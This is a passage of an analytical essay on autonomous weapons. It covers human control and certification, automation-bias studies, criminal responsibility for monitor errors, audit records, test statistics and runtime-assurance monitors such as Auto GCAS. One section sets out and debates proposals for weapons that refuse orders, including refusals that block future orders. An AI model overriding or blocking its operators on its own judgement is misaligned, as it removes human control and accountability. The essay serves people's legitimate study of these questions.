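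The extension argument doesn't need to go as far as either. It requires a person who set the limits for this mission, understood them, and knew roughly how reliably the weapon would keep to them. If there is such a person, the weapon's restraint does carry out human control over where, when and against what kinds of object the weapon may be used. It doesn't supply the judgement about the particular attack that Article 36, Roff and Moyes all consider essential.

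### Certification in place of control

Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that people can supply that judgement in combat. Cummings, a robotics professor who used to fly fighters for the US Navy, calls meaningful human control "illusory" and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. Her case supports a version of the substitution argument with these premises:

1. People in combat often fail to exercise real control over an attack.
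2. Testing can show that a weapon identifies targets, responds to changes and respects the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances.
3. Control matters because of the results it produces.

If all three are true, a weapon that passes the tests needs little or no supervision during an attack.

To support the first premise, Cummings describes an accident over northern Iraq in 1994. American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but a colleague on the same aircraft who was in contact with the fighters didn't know this. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. Cummings adds that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

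She would require certification at two layers. At the strategic layer, senior decision-makers would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, manufacturers and the armed forces would prove that the weapon can find and attack such a target with better odds than a human. She would also end American arms makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. In her view, Tomahawk cruise missiles already met the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, while weapons that relied on machine learning to recognise moving ones did not. She made that second judgement in 2019, and it is a poor guide to present software, but her standard doesn't depend on it.

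In her other example, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps. Certification would not have prevented this, because a certified weapon would have followed the same coordinates. Cummings concedes that people make mistakes at the strategic layer but replies that it is at least clear who is accountable for them. Some weapons transmit pictures until impact, which gives a pilot a last chance to notice such a mistake, but she expects stress and haste to make this check unreliable.

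The second premise also supports less than it seems to. Suppose crews attack the wrong object in 5 of every 100 attacks and a weapon does so in only 2, which earns it a certificate. If both of the weapon's mistakes involve buses that any person would recognise at a glance, the weapon and a supervisor together would do better than either alone. To show that supervision is unnecessary, a tester would have to show that the supervisor can't catch the remaining errors, or would cause more errors than he or she prevented. A certificate also applies only to conditions like those in the tests, so the weapon must be able to detect when it has left them, and this brings back the problem of who checks the monitor.

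### Two weapons with the same record

The third premise is a moral claim that a thought experiment can isolate. Weapon A has an operator who watches its video and can call off an attack. Nobody is in contact with weapon B after launch, and it relies on its own monitor. Each flies 100 missions, attacks 90 armoured vehicles and abandons 10 attacks because civilians have come too close. Neither harms a civilian. Is anything wrong with weapon B that isn't wrong with weapon A?

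One answer is that 100 missions are too few to compare the weapons. Weapon A's operator could have responded to news of a ceasefire, while weapon B's monitor responds only to what its designers anticipated. This is a good reason to prefer weapon A, but it still concerns the results of future missions. To set that reason aside, suppose that weapon B would match weapon A in every possible situation.

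Asaro would still object to weapon B. He warns against treating the soldier and the robot as "black boxes" and calling whichever makes fewer mistakes the more ethical. Counting mistakes can show how well a machine could make these decisions, but not whether it morally ought to make them. He compares killing in war to a trial. A defendant has a right to have people consider the evidence and question whether the rules fit the case, and a computer wouldn't satisfy that right even if it always reached the same verdict as they would. He argues that the law of war likewise obliges combatants to deliberate about the lives they may take, and that an automated process is not an acceptable replacement, however well it performs.

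In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz is more concerned with what happens to the people who fight. A person can pity an enemy whom the rules allow them to kill, and can feel the weight of the decision. Schwarz fears that people who hand such decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them, and believes that killing should always remain troubling. Her fear about lost ability is partly about results, because less practised officers may decide badly in later wars, but the rest of her argument is not. By assumption, weapon B spares everyone whom weapon A's operator would have spared, but with weapon B nobody chose to spare them.

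These objections apply mostly to the 90 strikes, in which the monitor detected no reason to stop and nobody considered the particular vehicle or the people inside it. Weapon B killed nobody in the 10 attacks it abandoned, so abandoning them did not violate a duty to deliberate before killing. Somebody who agrees with Asaro can therefore accept a machine's power to veto an attack without treating the absence of a veto as permission.

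Weapon A may not be much better, because if its operator stopped paying attention after the twentieth mission, nobody considered most of its targets either. Asaro says that a poorly trained person who must quickly approve a list of targets "may be no better than an automaton", and that it is irresponsible to design a system that puts people in this position. Holland Michel similarly dismisses control that consists of "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch".

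The case becomes harder if weapon B kills fewer civilians than weapon A, say ten fewer in every 100 missions. Insisting on a human decision would then lead to more civilian deaths, and the civilians weapon B would have spared might reasonably not care whether a person or a machine had spared them. Asaro replies that such good software could just as easily advise the operator, who would keep the final decision. This would be attractive if the operator had a working link, enough time and the ability to tell good advice from bad.

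### How supervision fails

Psychologists have studied that ability in many settings outside war. The best-known problem is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission are a particular danger with a self-monitoring weapon, because its operator may learn to assume that all is well when there is no warning.

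Automation bias can get worse as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The person supervising a very reliable monitor may therefore be poorly prepared to catch its rare mistakes.

People can also make the opposite error and reject a machine's good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example. On their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

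Boredom is another difficulty. Devitt compares supervising a slow machine to watching paint dry, since people's attention and sense of being in charge both fade. If a machine acts faster than they can follow, they may also avoid intervening for fear of being blamed, even when things are going badly. She suggests condensing the uneventful stretches and alerting people when something changes or is unclear. The Bluebottle, an Australian surveillance boat, crosses the ocean in roughly this way, with a remote operator taking over for tasks such as avoiding collisions. This gives the supervisor less to watch, but the supervisor then depends on the machine to recognise which events to report.

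Time pressure also changes how people think. Schwarz, drawing on a 2018 paper by Sharkey, contrasts slow, deliberate reasoning with the fast, automatic kind that people use for routine tasks. When people reason automatically, they fit incomplete information into a familiar story, suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. An operator with a few seconds to decide will mostly reason this way. Schwarz adds that frequent software updates can keep operators from forming an accurate idea of how the system behaves, so experience with an earlier version may mislead them.

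### Does showing a machine's confidence help?

If a weapon displayed its confidence in each identification, the operator could concentrate on the doubtful ones. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to read such a display. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move on a screen for one second. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence, and participants judged whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the stated confidence could help them. Participants did this 50 times and found out immediately after each judgement whether it was correct. The AI was right half the time, but the researchers varied how it reported its confidence.

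| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

These are large improvements for a task with a median length of nine minutes. Li and Steyvers explain them with a simple model:

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × log[c/(1 − c)]

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the probability the person assigns to the AI being right, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. At first, people treated a stated 50% as about 65%. In the group with an overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, so by the end they treated a stated 50% as about 13%.

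In the model, b and w change only when the person finds out whether the AI was right. A weapon's operator may wait days for a damage report or never get one, and may never discover whether an abandoned target was lawful. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent. Among people who saw the reversed display, 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. An operator would face a similar problem with a monitor that reports the most confidence when it encounters a good decoy.

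Knowing when a machine's confidence is low doesn't help much if the person is unsure too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI. An operator who sees only the same foggy image as the weapon has this problem, but one who has just heard on the radio that buses are leaving the town has information the weapon lacks.

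A machine's high certainty can also make the person checking it more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it wasn't. The effect is small, but it would make operators slightly less inclined to question the identifications for which the weapon's certainty is highest.

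Explanations had a similar effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where they made participants more confident without making them more accurate. After seeing the AI's answers but before seeing the explanations, participants were right 49.8% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. They would probably have done better to accept every answer.

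Better calibration doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 American online workers a model's rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the model cut its average error from 0.089 to 0.008 but didn't bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts, and a second experiment on loan applications found the same. Decisions followed the model more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers for the way people misread probabilities. On the curve they used, people treat 90% as about 79%, so the adjusted display has to exaggerate high probabilities. An army could do the same for its operators, but it would knowingly be showing them wrong figures, and following the model closely wouldn't help when the model was mistaken.

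Some results are more encouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study in which doctors' diagnoses were more accurate with an AI that gave confidence scores than with one that didn't. In its own question-answering experiment, explanations that pointed to specific evidence increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. A weapon that displayed "tracked vehicle, gun barrel visible" instead of "92%" would give its operator something to check.

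*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the participants in these studies were civilians with nothing at stake. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker where experts did realistic tasks, and many of the other studies used online workers who had little reason to check the AI's advice.

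Kahn and colleagues ran a study closer to military use. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave advice, and the participant could change the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong but the aircraft's features were visible, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the other group in 18.2%. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task before they received any advice. They scored 77% in practice rounds, while the other group scored 52%, which is close to chance. The estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but not for the three years between the two surveys.

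"Confidence" in this experiment meant how thoroughly others had tested the adviser, so it resembled Cummings's certificate more than a live score. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible in ordinary life. In the experiment, however, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. The label was therefore unrelated to its accuracy, and a certificate like it can make people more likely to accept a mistaken identification.

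None of these experiments put anyone in charge of a weapon, but they suggest that a confidence score is most useful to someone with independent information and the time to use it. Designers can build this kind of checking into the procedure. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice when the interface makes them engage with the explanation before they decide. Holland Michel suggests an interface that won't let the user approve an attack until they have checked other sources for signs of civilians nearby. That is practical for a drone operator watching a parked lorry, but a ship's crew with a missile seconds away would not have time for it.

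## Who answers when the weapon refuses, aborts or fails

A supervisor who can stop an attack is also someone to blame if it goes wrong. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame, a problem now known as the *responsibility gap*. In his example, an unmanned aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It attacks with full knowledge of the situation and for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument has five steps:

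1. A side fights justly only if someone can justly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers aren't to blame if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, or if it makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander isn't to blame if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the order then doesn't determine what it does.
4. The machine isn't to blame, because blame implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine can't suffer.
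5. Nobody is therefore to blame, and using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow defends the first step as the minimum respect owed to the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who decided on a death and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically do so. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to answer for what they do.

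Self-regulation mainly affects the third step. If a monitor reliably keeps a weapon within the commander's limits, the commander's order determines more of what happens. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly argues that people can remain responsible for systems they use to extend their will. But this depends on the type of monitor. A timer that disarms the warhead after twenty minutes makes a weapon more like an artillery shell, and Sparrow agrees that an officer answers for shells that land off target. A monitor that learns from experience, or works out what the law requires, adds choices that no person made and makes the weapon more like the child soldier.

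The third step is also doubtful. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the chain of command already spreads responsibility among many people. An officer who releases a weapon knowing that it may choose badly has decided to take that risk, and we can blame the officer for that decision. Most weapons described so far also have much less autonomy than Sparrow had in mind. The moral gap is therefore narrower than he feared, although convicting an officer would still be much harder than assigning blame.

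### What a prosecutor must prove

Two treaties, Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), define the main war crimes for attacks on civilians, but they differ over the state of mind a prosecutor must prove. Bo (2022) explains the difference in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It matters if a weapon hits a bus full of civilians.

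| State of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hit the passengers | Enough | Enough |
| Is practically certain the attack will hit them | Enough | Enough |
| Sees the risk and goes ahead | Enough, on a common reading | Not enough on the ICC's present reading, which some lawyers dispute |
| Carelessly fails to notice the risk | Not enough | Not enough |

The ICC confirmed its strict reading in the Katanga case, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). Neither treaty has a separate crime for attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so courts have prosecuted such attacks as attacks on civilians.

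Commanders can also be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes. The Rome Statute's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors* applies to a commander who knew, or should have known, that forces under his or her control were committing crimes, and who failed to take reasonable steps. "Should have known" is a much lower standard, but the rule still requires that somebody else committed a crime. The legal blog Rethinking SLIC points out that a robot can't form the necessary intent, so there may be no crime to hold the commander responsible for.

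States are held responsible under different rules from individuals. The Rome Statute's *Individual criminal responsibility* does not affect state responsibility, and Additional Protocol I makes each side in a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do. A claimant has to prove that the state broke a rule, but not that any individual had a guilty mind. What people knew still matters for rules such as the duty to take precautions, which depend on the information reasonably available at the time.

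### The monitor misses an unlawful attack

Suppose a munition labels a bus as a troop carrier, its monitor detects nothing wrong, and the passengers die. The *commander* expected it to attack troop carriers and so did not intend to hit civilians. In the earlier example of a monitor in changed weather, 31% of 650 attacks hit the wrong thing. A commander who knew that figure would be practically certain that some attacks would go wrong, but not that any particular one would. No court has yet had to decide whether being certain that some will go wrong is enough. A commander who knew the figure and went ahead could more easily be guilty under Additional Protocol I, and one who had never asked about it might be guilty under neither treaty. Armies may not have told commanders what to ask. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard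 for a commander who acts on an AI's targeting recommendation.

The operator may have watched the attack without stopping it. Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute both describe war crimes as actions, such as launching an attack, and neither makes failing to take precautions a crime in itself. Most national legal systems punish people who fail to prevent harm they had a duty to prevent, and Additional Protocol I requires states to do so for grave breaches. The Rome Statute has no such general clause because its drafters deleted one. Even where failing to act can be a crime, the operator must have had a working link to the weapon and enough time to stop the attack.

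The operator must also have realised that something was wrong. If the monitor gave no warning, the defence can argue that nothing suggested the vehicle was a bus. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, summarising other work by Bo, reports that even a lower standard of intent often wouldn't lead to a conviction, because working with such machines changes how people perceive risks.

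To convict the *developer*, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew the monitor would miss buses, and that the developer's conduct caused deaths that may occur years later and after many other people's decisions. On Sparrow's reasoning, a developer who disclosed the weakness has passed responsibility to the buyer, but one who hid a failed test has not. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, adds that opaque software may make it impossible to establish the cause.

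The state is the most promising defendant, but it can argue that its forces made a reasonable mistake. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Good test results would support the state's argument, while a report that the monitor failed in snow would undermine it. States can also pay compensation without admitting liability. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

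The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo was replying, argues that much the same is true of soldiers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle he honestly believes is a tank isn't a war criminal either, so Heller thinks the gap matters only if machines make it larger. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks every wrongful death in war now has a culprit. Bo accepts that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable, and points out that nobody has the statistics on human targeting errors needed for Heller's comparison. Bo also notes that, by May 2025, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an attack with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting.

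### The monitor stops a lawful attack

Suppose a munition's monitor misclassifies a pattern on a rocket launcher's tarpaulin as a red cross and holds fire, and the launcher then kills six soldiers from the side using the munition. Holding fire on a lawful target isn't a war crime, whatever the commander, operator or developer knew. A state also normally owes other states nothing for the loss of its own troops.

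The families would have to rely on national law. The commander might face discipline for relying on a munition despite knowing that it held fire too often to protect the unit. The operator might too, if the warning was plainly false and the operator had the time and authority to override it. A claim against the developer would depend on whether it knew, or should have known, about the defect, and American arms makers have the legal protection that Cummings wants to abolish. States can also face claims. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq pursue negligence claims against the government over equipment, including the lack of technology that might have stopped one British tank from firing on another.

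Such deaths would be foreseeable. In the earlier example, the monitor stopped 90 of 900 correct attacks even in familiar conditions, and a commander should know this rate just as a gunner knows how many shells fail to explode. Whoever sets the threshold also faces uneven legal pressure, because prosecutors rarely bring cases over mistaken attacks on foreign civilians, while the death of six comrades will probably lead to an inquiry. An army that responds only to the deaths of its own soldiers will gradually set its monitors to stop fewer attacks.

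### An operator overrides a correct warning

Prosecuting an operator who was warned about the bus and attacked anyway is harder than it looks, because the warning could have been wrong. In the example, half of the monitor's warnings in familiar conditions were false alarms, so an operator who overrides one knows there is an even chance that the target is wrong. That is far from the practical certainty the Rome Statute requires, although going ahead could well be reckless under Additional Protocol I. The case also depends on what else the operator knew. An operator who had just heard from a scout that the bus was carrying troops might have acted reasonably, while one who zoomed in and saw children at the windows would have no excuse.

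The rule on a *commander's* responsibility for subordinates fits this case better, because the subordinate is a person. A commander who did nothing after receiving reports that operators were deliberately attacking civilians could be guilty. If the operators were merely reckless, there may again be no crime under the Rome Statute for the commander to answer for. Civilian superiors, such as the manager of a contractor's drone team, are harder to convict. Under the provision set out in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, they must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

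The *developer* can reply that the monitor worked. A prosecutor would need evidence that the company knew operators were learning to ignore the monitor because of its false alarms, and would still have to explain why the operator's choice didn't break the chain of causation. The *state* is in its weakest position here, because one of its soldiers had the relevant information and it can't easily claim that nobody could have known.

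### Should a weapon be able to refuse an order?

An override would be unnecessary if the weapon always obeyed, but even soldiers must sometimes disobey. Under customary law, every combatant has a duty to disobey a *manifestly* unlawful order, meaning one that an ordinary person would recognise at once as illegal. Someone who carries out such an order can't use it as a defence. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), argue that future machines should also refuse orders, including some that a soldier would have to obey.

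They would run each order through a series of checks:

1. Is the order authentic?
2. Is the target lawful, is the expected harm proportionate, and has the attacker taken all practicable precautions?
3. Does the order comply with other applicable law and the country's own military rules? This check would also look for motives such as revenge or fear.

The machine repeats the second and third checks until the attack is complete. If it finds a problem, it can respond in three ways. In *passive* refusal, it reports the problem to the person who gave the order and lets them issue a similar one. In *active* refusal, it rejects the order immediately but still evaluates similar orders. In *preventative* refusal, it rejects the order immediately and blocks similar ones in future.

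Grimal and Pollard suggest that such checks might have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, by detecting its identification signal. This is a strong example because, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had already rejected correct advice. Grimal and Pollard also compare machine refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects a pilot's error. This example is weaker because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of the entire Boeing 737 MAX fleet.

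Their second check requires the software to judge proportionality, which they think is possible because people and objects can "ultimately be assigned values". Asaro rejects that assumption. The third check would produce different results in different armies. In 2006 an American lieutenant refused to deploy to Iraq because he thought the war was unlawful, and the courts would not hear that defence. A German major who refused to work on a project that might support the same war won his case in 2005, because German law protected his freedom of conscience. Grimal and Pollard expect programmers to build such national differences into the machines.

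Holland Michel raises a more fundamental objection in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, which is that preventing people from breaking the law isn't the same as enabling them to comply with it. A user whose weapon refuses an unlawful order has neither broken the law nor followed it, and loses some of the capacity to choose between the two. This worry seems overstated for an officer who orders a massacre, because the officer still made a choice and the Rome Statute punishes attempts as well as completed crimes. The objection is stronger for a conscientious officer who gradually stops checking targets because the weapon is supposed to refuse the bad ones.

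A soldier has a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order and may go to prison for obeying it, but a weapon has no such duty, even if it is built to check its orders. The person who gave the order must therefore answer for it just as if the weapon had been a rifle, and should not be able to argue in defence that the weapon did not block the order.

Passive refusal seems the most defensible of the three, because it leaves the decision with a person who has more information. Preventative refusal is much riskier, because an enemy who learned how to trigger it could disable a whole fleet, and soldiers might die while their commanders tried to unlock it. Whichever kind an army chooses, the weapon should be able to refuse only orders to attack, not orders to stop.

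### What a record can prove

A self-monitoring weapon can record its confidence, its warnings and every override. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, proposes continuously archiving how a system functioned, the sequence of its decisions and its operators' inputs, partly to support legal review. Such an archive could settle some of the dispute if everyone involved in a fatal attack blames someone else.

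A timestamped record would be most useful when an operator overrides a warning. If the warning appeared at 14:02:10 and the operator dismissed it at 14:02:14, the record would show that the operator spent at most four seconds on it. A source told +972 Magazine, about Israel's use of Lavender, that they personally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. Timestamps could also be used to check that claim.

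But the record can't prove what the operator believed. Four seconds may reflect indifference, or a radio message that the archive didn't capture. A recorded confidence of 97% proves only that the software produced that number, not that the target was a tank. If the targeting system, the monitor and the archive all rely on one camera, the archive will preserve any mistake they share, and investigators will need evidence from the ground. When the monitor misses an error, the record will show that no warning appeared, which helps the defence. A munition that loses contact and then explodes leaves only the data it sent before the link failed.

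Records are more useful when they cover many attacks, because they can then show whether the weapon's confidence was calibrated, provided that somebody established what it hit. They can also make it harder for a commander to plead ignorance. A commander who has read three reports of mistaken attacks in snow, and launches again in snow, is aware of the risk. In the table above, that counts as recklessness rather than carelessness. Recklessness may be enough under Additional Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute, and filling gaps in the evidence does not close that gap in the law.

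A weapon's records may also lead people to blame the wrong person. Bo cites aviation research in which control shifted to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot. A weapon's operator could be blamed in the same way if the records included every button the operator pressed but not the meeting at which managers chose the threshold. To be fair to operators, the records would have to include who set each limit, which test results those people had seen, and who decided that the results were good enough.

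### Punishing the machine

A few philosophers have instead attacked the fourth step of Sparrow's argument. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes giving robots "machine guilt", an internal state that represents having done wrong and how serious the wrong was. Criticism from people would trigger this state, which would make the robot revise its assessment of similar actions. Machine guilt is meant to change what the robot does next time, whereas Arkin's guilt score only switches weapons off. The robot would feel no pain. On this account, whether we would have reason to punish it depends on why we punish people.

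If the purpose of punishment is to correct behaviour, criticism that changes the robot might count, though it could equally be called "retraining". If the purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer, Sparrow's objection still applies. Punishing one robot also would not deter others in the way that a trial might deter officers. Many of the weapons discussed here are loitering munitions, which destroy themselves in the attack and so could not be punished.

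People do blame machines, however. In a 2012 experiment that The Gradient describes, a robot called Robovie wrongly told participants that they had lost a game, and 65% of them held it at least partly accountable. Nobody held a vending machine accountable. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* cites a study in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue. These findings don't show that the robots deserved blame, but they suggest that a public satisfied with condemning a drone may lose interest in the people who built and launched it.

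Most theorists find punishing robots absurd, as The Gradient's essay admits, and it would involve transferring responsibility to machines, which the Geneva drafts reject. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), the campaign's statement to the March session, welcomed the draft's continued recognition that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The campaign also wants users to understand how their weapons work, because it holds that people can be meaningfully responsible only for weapons they meaningfully control.

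## Can anyone verify the monitor before combat?

Whether a commander deserves blame for a monitor's mistakes depends partly on what anyone could have known about them before launch. Engineers and lawyers examine a weapon in several ways, and it may pass one test but fail another.

*Verification* establishes whether a system meets its written requirements, and *validation* establishes whether those requirements are right for the people who will use it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, phrases these as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" The legal review described earlier separately examines whether the weapon's use would be lawful.

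Suppose the monitor must block an attack whenever the targeting software is less than 95% confident. Engineers can verify the monitor by feeding it every possible score. But if the software is 97% confident that a school bus is a troop carrier, the monitor will meet its requirement and let the attack proceed. Validation should reveal that the requirement was inadequate.

A weapon can also do exactly what its army wanted and still fail the legal review. For example, an army might want a monitor that permits any strike expected to kill fewer than ten civilians. The law requires weighing expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of each attack, so this fixed limit would permit unlawful strikes on many targets.

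### How many clean tests are enough?

Let p be the probability that a weapon attacks the wrong object in any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a weapon passes n tests without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the weapon would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 attacks therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake. If the weapon makes one mistake, it takes about 4,700 tests.

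Stricter standards soon become impractical to verify by testing. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at a rate of about one in a billion flight hours, as Hobbs and colleagues note. A thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years without such a failure to demonstrate that rate from their flight record alone.

Testing the monitor is harder than testing the weapon, because the monitor has something to catch only when the targeting software makes a mistake. If the software errs once in 100 attacks, 3,000 test attacks will produce about 30 mistakes. Even if the monitor catches all 30, testers can conclude only that it probably misses fewer than one in 10. They can speed up testing by inducing mistakes, for example by showing the software a bus painted like an army lorry, but the result then depends on whether those mistakes resemble the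 ones the software makes on its own.

The tests must also be independent of one another and resemble combat. If a drone passes 3,000 tests by flying past the same parked lorry on a sunny afternoon, the result is closer to one passed test than to 3,000, because the conditions barely change.

### When the monitor and the targeting software fail together

There is a tempting way to avoid most of this work. Testers could run 300 clean tests to show that the targeting software errs less than once in 100 attacks, and 30 with planted mistakes to show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 10. They would then multiply the two limits:

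P(wrong attack) = P(software errs) × P(monitor misses, given that the software errs) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

That makes 330 tests instead of 3,000. The multiplication is sound, but the second probability has to describe the mistakes that the software really makes, including the common-cause failures described earlier. Suppose the monitor shares the software's camera and misses six in 10 of the real mistakes:

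P(wrong attack) = 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006

The weapon now attacks the wrong object six times in 1,000, compared with the one in 1,000 that the testers reported. Something as ordinary as fog could produce this rate if it caused five of every nine targeting mistakes and the monitor missed all of those, along with one in 10 of the rest.

The monitor is still worth having because it stops four in every 10 wrong attacks. But a commander who relies on the figure of 1 in 1,000 may accept missions that he or she would have rejected at 6 in 1,000.

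Tests of the complete weapon would expose the problem, but only if the test range was as foggy as the battlefield. At the true rate, 3,000 attacks would then include about 18 wrong ones. Independent sensors, which Devitt recommends, would also reduce the number of shared mistakes.

### The system that keeps fighters from hitting the ground

A formal proof can establish more than any number of tests because it covers every case its mathematical model includes. Proofs about large neural networks are usually impractical, so engineers often leave the network unproved and add a simpler monitor and backup controller, an approach Hobbs and colleagues call *runtime assurance*. The monitor watches the vehicle and the commands from its main controller. When a command would break a safety rule, the backup controller takes over or changes the command.

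The main controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. The proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so it doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat it when the main controller changes.

Hobbs and colleagues explain the mathematics with a car heading for a wall. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the car's speed and a the rate at which full braking slows it. "Do not hit the wall" could simply mean d > 0. But a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour satisfies that rule and is about to crash. The monitor needs a stricter rule that allows for braking:

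d − v²/(2a) > 0

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor always brakes before the car is within 25 metres of the wall, the car can't hit it, whatever the driver does.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does something similar for fighter aircraft. It predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot to steer away. If the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the wings level at the last moment, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

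In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last, which makes sense because a monitor might otherwise seize the controls during a low-level attack run. Pilots can also override the system.

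Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. These figures come from a manufacturer with a product to sell, but the US Air Force released a video of the Arizona rescue. Customers seem convinced, and the trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit the system to two more types of aircraft.

Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the recoveries were independent, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 1 in 560. But recoveries on the same flight share an aircraft, a pilot and the weather. In the worst case they all succeed or fail together, which leaves only 103 independent tests and a bound of about 1 in 34. So the flight tests alone wouldn't justify much trust. The rest of the confidence comes from physics, since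 engineers know very well how an F-16 climbs and the terrain is fixed.

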